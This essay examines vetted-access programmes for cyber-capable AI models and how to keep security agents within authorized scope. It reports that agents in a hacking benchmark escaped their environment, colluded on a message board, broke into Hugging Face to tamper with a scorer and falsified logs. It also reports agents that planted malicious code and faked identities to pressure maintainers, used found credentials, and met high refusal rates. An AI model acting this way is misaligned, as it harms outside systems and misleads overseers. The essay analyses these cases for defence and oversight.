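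Blue made almost no difference to this kind of work because it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's own refusals. In one example, a user asked for a Mac program that would decrypt a browser's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a program could help a red team imitate a thief or a real thief take over people's accounts.

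The test measures willingness to help rather than judgement, so a model that helped every criminal who asked would score 100%. The test also leaves out the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless. Comparisons with other companies are also difficult because, according to GAO, there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI.

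Vetting hasn't ended mistaken refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models when OpenAI introduced the two tiers. Anthropic still warns approved users that its safeguards may block work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even to Red customers.

There is some evidence that the less restricted models help. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this quotation for its announcement, so this satisfied customer's experience may not be typical.

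The companies have also published counts of software flaws. The number fixed matters more than the number found, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it.

| Work | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, by June | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | Anthropic's June announcement gives no total |
| OpenAI using GPT-5.6-Cyber, by August | Over 400 in an operating-system kernel, at least five in a mobile operating system, three in a database and two in Chrome's V8 engine | OpenAI named one V8 flaw that Google had fixed and was working with others on repairs |
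| GPT-6 Cyber, by November | At least 81 in Firefox and one in the Brotli compression tool, plus working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel | All of them, according to Johnson |

Only the Glasswing figure clearly counts what vetted participants found. The August figures come from OpenAI's research, and the November ones from its demonstration of what its new model could do. Both sets are good evidence that the models can help defenders, but weaker evidence about what customers have done with their access. OpenAI also credits Codex Security with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by April, but that product scans code and is not a tier of the trusted-access programme.

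In June Anthropic wrote that checking flaws, telling the owners and repairing them now took longer than finding them. A programme that produced 10,000 reports and 500 repairs would leave owners with 9,500 known, unrepaired flaws, and attackers with the same models could be looking for them too.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to take over the account of someone who has passed them. The cover of GAO's assessment illustrates this with a defender's stolen credential, labelled "FAKE". Attackers have already used API keys stolen from Anthropic customers.

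Both companies have responded with account security. OpenAI's individual users need a hardware key. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week. From 15 December 2026 these customers will have to stop using such keys and sign in with methods that resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details). Red Team customers already face both rules in Anthropic's developer console, and must attest that they use company-controlled devices and check their employees' backgrounds.

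These measures do less against someone who rents out their account. A person can pass an identity check, then hand over the laptop and the hardware key for money. OpenAI forbids customers to sell or share access, but it has to detect the sale to enforce the rule. Monitoring might reveal a change in how the account is used, and the list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber makes it harder to use an account from somewhere else.

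Dishonest employees are even harder to catch, because they have the right device, address and job. A vetted company could hire someone like the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases. Background checks would catch some impostors but wouldn't have stopped Nathan Van Buren or Michael Thomas, who used their real identities.

A programme can still be worthwhile with a few dishonest members. Suppose 200 organisations each fill 75 places, giving 15,000 people access, and one person in 1,000 is malicious, making 15 attackers in total. At that 0.1% risk, the limit on the ratio of harm to benefit is 999, which would justify helping with the request whose ratio was 500 but not the one whose ratio was 100,000. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with OpenAI's other safeguards.

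### Small and foreign defenders

Large companies can more easily afford audits, certifications and staff to fill in applications. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that the open-source projects these companies depend on lack corporate defence budgets. Their maintainers, who are often unpaid, may receive a flood of reports from other people's AI tools without equally good tools for repairs.

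Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, and open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes $35 million in free credits from Anthropic, meant largely for open-source maintainers, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in free credits for defenders. A small business that can't qualify for Red might still benefit by hiring one of OpenAI's partners.

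These replies answer only part of the objection. A maintainer with Defense Access can check whether a reported flaw is real, but neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier. In OpenAI's August test, an independent researcher using Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol would have got almost none of the advanced help. A small defender also lacks the money to hire a partner.

Foreign defenders can qualify for Anthropic's programmes. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic accepts passports and evidence from international bodies. Anthropic's rules are much less restrictive than the British proposal to protect only accredited British nationals. But a foreign power company seeking Specialized Access would have to let the US government take part in the review, and might be reluctant to describe how it tests its grid.

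The US government can also intervene more directly, and at one point issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's programme has continued and now covers later Mythos models, but a defender who relies on a model from another country can still lose access without breaking any rule.

### The dispute over Daybreak data

Vetted users usually have to let the AI company keep records of what they do. Anthropic requires this by default so that it can look for misuse, although organisations with an exemption can avoid it for internal work. It also plans to let some organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI doesn't promise Daybreak customers that it will delete their data immediately.

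Security researchers have unusual reason to worry about an AI company's records of their conversations, because these may describe unfixed flaws in other people's software. Anyone who broke into the records could learn about those flaws.

In late October 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that from 29 November it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if members had turned off the setting that allows training. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) explains that this surprised people because OpenAI had required individual members to use its strongest account protection, which turned that setting off automatically, and had previously left their sessions out of training. Business customers were exempt.

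Researchers complained that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with them. Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse, not to learn from defenders' work. The original message was broader. It covered improving OpenAI's models, "including" by strengthening safeguards, which left room for other kinds of training.

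OpenAI had a better case for monitoring vetted users than for training on the records. Neither company confirms each test with the system's owner, so OpenAI's records may be the only way to discover that a vetted user attacked a stranger's server. That reason for keeping the records doesn't extend to using them to build a better product. Business customers were exempt, so the burden would have fallen on individual researchers, who had the least power to negotiate.

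### Who counts as a defender

A trusted-access programme gives a private company the power to decide whose security work deserves help. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in April, writing that it wasn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating decisions over time.

OpenAI's current rules leave more room for judgement. The company also considers the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Proof of identity can't establish the last of these. A volunteer who maintains an obscure program might do a great deal for its users but have trouble explaining this to a reviewer.

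Anthropic publishes more specific criteria and partly relies on other organisations' judgements. It accepts accreditations, audit certificates and membership of an established association of security teams. This reduces its discretion but favours people who already have standing in the profession. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and continue to use Anthropic's public models. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

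Governments could decide who gets access instead, but the narrow British proposal for protecting researchers suggests that they wouldn't necessarily admit more people. They already have a different role in OpenAI's programme, which gave US and British government institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards. Those tests can show whether the model is dangerous, but they don't check whether OpenAI has treated a rejected applicant fairly.

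A company's refusal is less serious than a criminal conviction, so it doesn't need the same safeguards as a trial. It becomes more serious if only one or two companies have models good enough for the work, because an applicant can't simply go elsewhere. A written reason and an independent appeal would then be worth having.

### Models that anyone can download

An attacker can avoid vetting by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers' safeguards fail against adversaries who control such a model. They also think AI agents worsen the problem, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets automatically can profit even if only a few attacks succeed.

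Anthropic expected the advantage of restricted access to be temporary. In June 2026, it predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and might release them without protections against misuse.

The usual argument for vetting is that it gives defenders a head start. O’Shei accepts this but points out that everyone else still has to withstand the same abilities once they are widely available. A six-month head start helps a software company that finds and repairs its flaws in that time, but it does little for a hospital that takes a year to install the repair. Once the repair is public, attackers can also study it to find the flaw in the old version.

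The spread of open-weight models also changes which requests justify vetting. If one of them can write an attack equally well, refusing prevents very little damage, and the request moves from the middle band towards the lowest. Providers would then have reason to drop identity checks for that request and keep them for abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

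## Keeping an authorized agent within its scope

A trusted-access programme checks the people who give an AI agent its instructions. The agent then chooses many of its own actions, some of which may affect systems whose owners never gave permission. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Vetting users would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the agents in one of its own security tests.

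### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent attacks a vulnerable program and tries to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI intended each agent to stay in an isolated environment. Some of the exercises were extremely difficult, and many agents left their permitted environment and looked for ways to cheat.

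In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

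The records included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. They had already found a general way to get the flags, but wrongly expected the scorer to fail them if the cheating was obvious. Others were looking for answers to particular exercises, or for credentials and computing resources to share. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

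An internal OpenAI model did most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

OpenAI supplied the records and agreed the limits of the inquiry with the investigators, who took no payment. The inquiry didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion went, so it can't show how much damage the agents did. Its findings about motives are less certain than its numbers because they depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

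### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that company officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, obstructing the state's investigation, and ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

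Some evidence supports the claim about warning signs. Greenblatt cites an OpenAI presentation saying that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. This doesn't show when OpenAI's staff noticed the boards or understood what they might lead to.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but if the whole industry knew about the problem, the attack was also easier to foresee.

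California bases its claims on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community) rather than on the CFAA. The main CFAA offence requires intentional access, which would be hard to show because California accuses OpenAI of failing to stop its agents, not of sending them to Hugging Face. The state's claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so the state can pursue them without identifying a person who intended the break-in.

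California's attorney general is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the state's other requests could matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky.

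### A legitimate test with an unauthorized target

OpenAI controlled the test environment and could authorize any attack inside it, but it had no authority over Hugging Face's servers. An authorization's scope is the list of systems and actions it covers. Hugging Face's servers were outside that scope, so attacking them was an intrusion even though a legitimate operator had told the agents to hack.

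Permission has to cover each action an agent takes and each system that action affects, even when the operator is honest and the task is security testing. OpenAI now treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions as separate ways GPT-6 Astra could cause severe harm.

An agent can also attack the wrong system while apparently following its instructions. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which the fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Its mistake was similar to that of the tester who mistyped an address, except that the model had the right name for its target.

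Sometimes an agent's instructions leave out something important. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. They didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

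AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Agents went out of scope partly because some of the instructions were faulty and led them to conclude that they couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. They also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools didn't include permission to deceive strangers. AISI wrote that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed instructions about such limits.

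### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its authority because somebody has tricked it. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an early example, which he called the confused deputy problem. A company's shared computer had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the company's billing records.

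Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. An access matrix like Lampson's would have allowed the change, because the compiler's row correctly listed permission to write there. The system had no record of whose authority the compiler was using for each part of its work.

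Hardy proposed combining a file's name with the permission to use it. Users who wanted output in a particular file would have to give the compiler their own permission to write to it. The user in his example had no permission to write to the billing file, so the compiler could not have used its own by mistake.

AI agents face the same problem when they read text written by outsiders. Suppose Priya asks an agent to summarise the week's support emails, and a stranger has hidden in one of them an instruction to send out the customer list. Priya and her agent have permission to open the list, but the stranger doesn't. If the agent obeys, the file server receives a request that the account is permitted to make. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The instruction can also be in a web page or a file.

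Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply here. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but an AI model receives Priya's request and the stranger's email together as text and has to work out which parts to obey. The system around the model can still help by letting the agent read the emails without access to the customer list, or by stopping it from sending anything outside the company.

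Models have become better at ignoring such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, using 1,810 attacks. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If it did equally well in practice, an agent that read 10,000 hostile pages would still follow the instructions on about 21 of them.

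Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have tricked the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they weren't confused deputies in Hardy's sense. But many of them acted on messages from other agents, which had no authority to change the task. OpenAI later tested how models respond to a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as one to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

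### Checking targets and actions

Suppose Priya's company hires a testing firm to attack three of its servers over two nights, and the firm gives the job to an agent. The client, the firm and the AI provider could add checks at several points.

Before the test, the provider could ask the client to prove that it controls the servers by placing a random code from the provider on each one. This check would have stopped Irregular's agent, because the owner of the real website had never received a code. However, it shows only that someone can change the server. Like proof of administering a cloud account, it wouldn't stop an intruder with Priya's password, or a customer who rents space on a machine but has no right to let anyone attack it. Cloud companies also reassign network addresses from one customer to another, so the provider would have to repeat the check shortly before the attack.

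The client could sign a scope document that lists the servers, the permitted actions and the hours. A digital signature shows that someone with the client's signing key approved the document and that nobody has altered it since. Software can check each connection the agent attempts against the document and block any it doesn't permit. The signature doesn't show that the signer was entitled to give permission. In the Iowa courthouse case, the sheriff objected to the testers' letter on the grounds that its signers weren't entitled to give it.

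A scope document can also be correctly signed but badly written. If it listed the target only by name, Irregular's agent could have complied with it, because the stranger's website had that name. If it covered the systems to attack but not the use of the internet, it would have the same gap as AISI's instructions. The safest rule is to forbid anything the document doesn't mention, though the agent may then have to stop whenever it needs an ordinary tool that nobody thought to list.

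When the test begins, the company can give the agent its own credential, valid for three servers and two nights, instead of lending it adm-04. This applies the principle of least privilege, and a stolen credential would soon expire. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a standard form for such credentials in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins, so that a credential identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the limits of its permission. A server could then distinguish Priya from her agent, which was not possible from the logs in the worked example.

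Giving an agent narrow credentials doesn't help if it finds others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials. In a simulation OpenAI ran using its own past coding tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret key in a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although the conversation contained no explicit permission to take the key. Limits on where an agent can connect help because they apply whatever credentials it holds. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its simulated networks for this reason, and will require staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

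During the test, the agent could ask a person to approve high-risk steps, such as deleting data or attacking a new server. OpenAI tested a similar rule in simulated office work designed to provoke mistakes. The rule told agents when to ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It reduced the share of tasks with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell most, from 38.0% to 7.4%.

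An approval shows that someone agreed to the step as the agent described it. That person might not understand the step or might have no authority over the server. If the agent asked 200 times a night, reviewing each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes, and the reviewer might start approving requests without reading them. The system also has to stop the agent until an answer arrives. In simulated tests, AISI found that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

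Finally, the company can keep logs that connect each action to the agent, the permission it used and a named person responsible for it. These would help an investigator find out who set the agent's task and whether the action was in scope. They can't prevent the action, and if someone has stolen Priya's account, the logs will list her as the person responsible. It also matters how quickly the company detects a problem. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. AISI then contained it within about an hour, and now plans to monitor tests as they run.

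Agents may also interfere with the logs. More than 7% of the records in the Hugging Face investigation contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified, although the examples the investigators saw were obvious trials. Agents also tried to edit past records. The investigators did not see them change the main record, but the attempts are a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't reach them.

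### Training agents to stay in scope

Developers can also train models to respect limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told Johnson that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The company wanted the model to follow instructions about "what you should touch and what you should not touch" in a customer's code or systems.

Johnson reports that the model was better at staying within scope in OpenAI's internal tests. Because it had practised on a copy of the incident, doing well in a similar test would be weak evidence that it would respect limits in other situations.

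OpenAI's detailed figures for GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it released in September, are more informative on this. After the break-in, OpenAI added off-limits services to some of ExploitGym's hardest exercises to see whether models would attack them to get the flag. It hadn't built training exercises to match this test, although Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorized actions in general. OpenAI wrote two other tests after Astra's training had finished. All three tests used the models' highest reasoning setting.

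| How often the model went past a limit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits service in a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases and removed its usual safeguards, so these rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. Its simulation with past coding tasks is closer to ordinary use. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

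AISI got a less favourable result when it independently tested Astra in a simulated security exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to get the code accepted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra behaved this way more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

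The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI's exercise offered two particular services to attack, while AISI's offered a simulated internet, with no instructions about whether the agent could use it. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning that strangers' projects are also off limits. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary.

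Astra often considered in its written reasoning whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only targets it correctly identified as fake, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, so an agent's belief that a target is fake is not a reliable safeguard.

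Astra went out of scope far less often when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, doing so in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tests could still expect about 40 violations. It would need network controls to stop those, since the agent would already have the clearer instructions.
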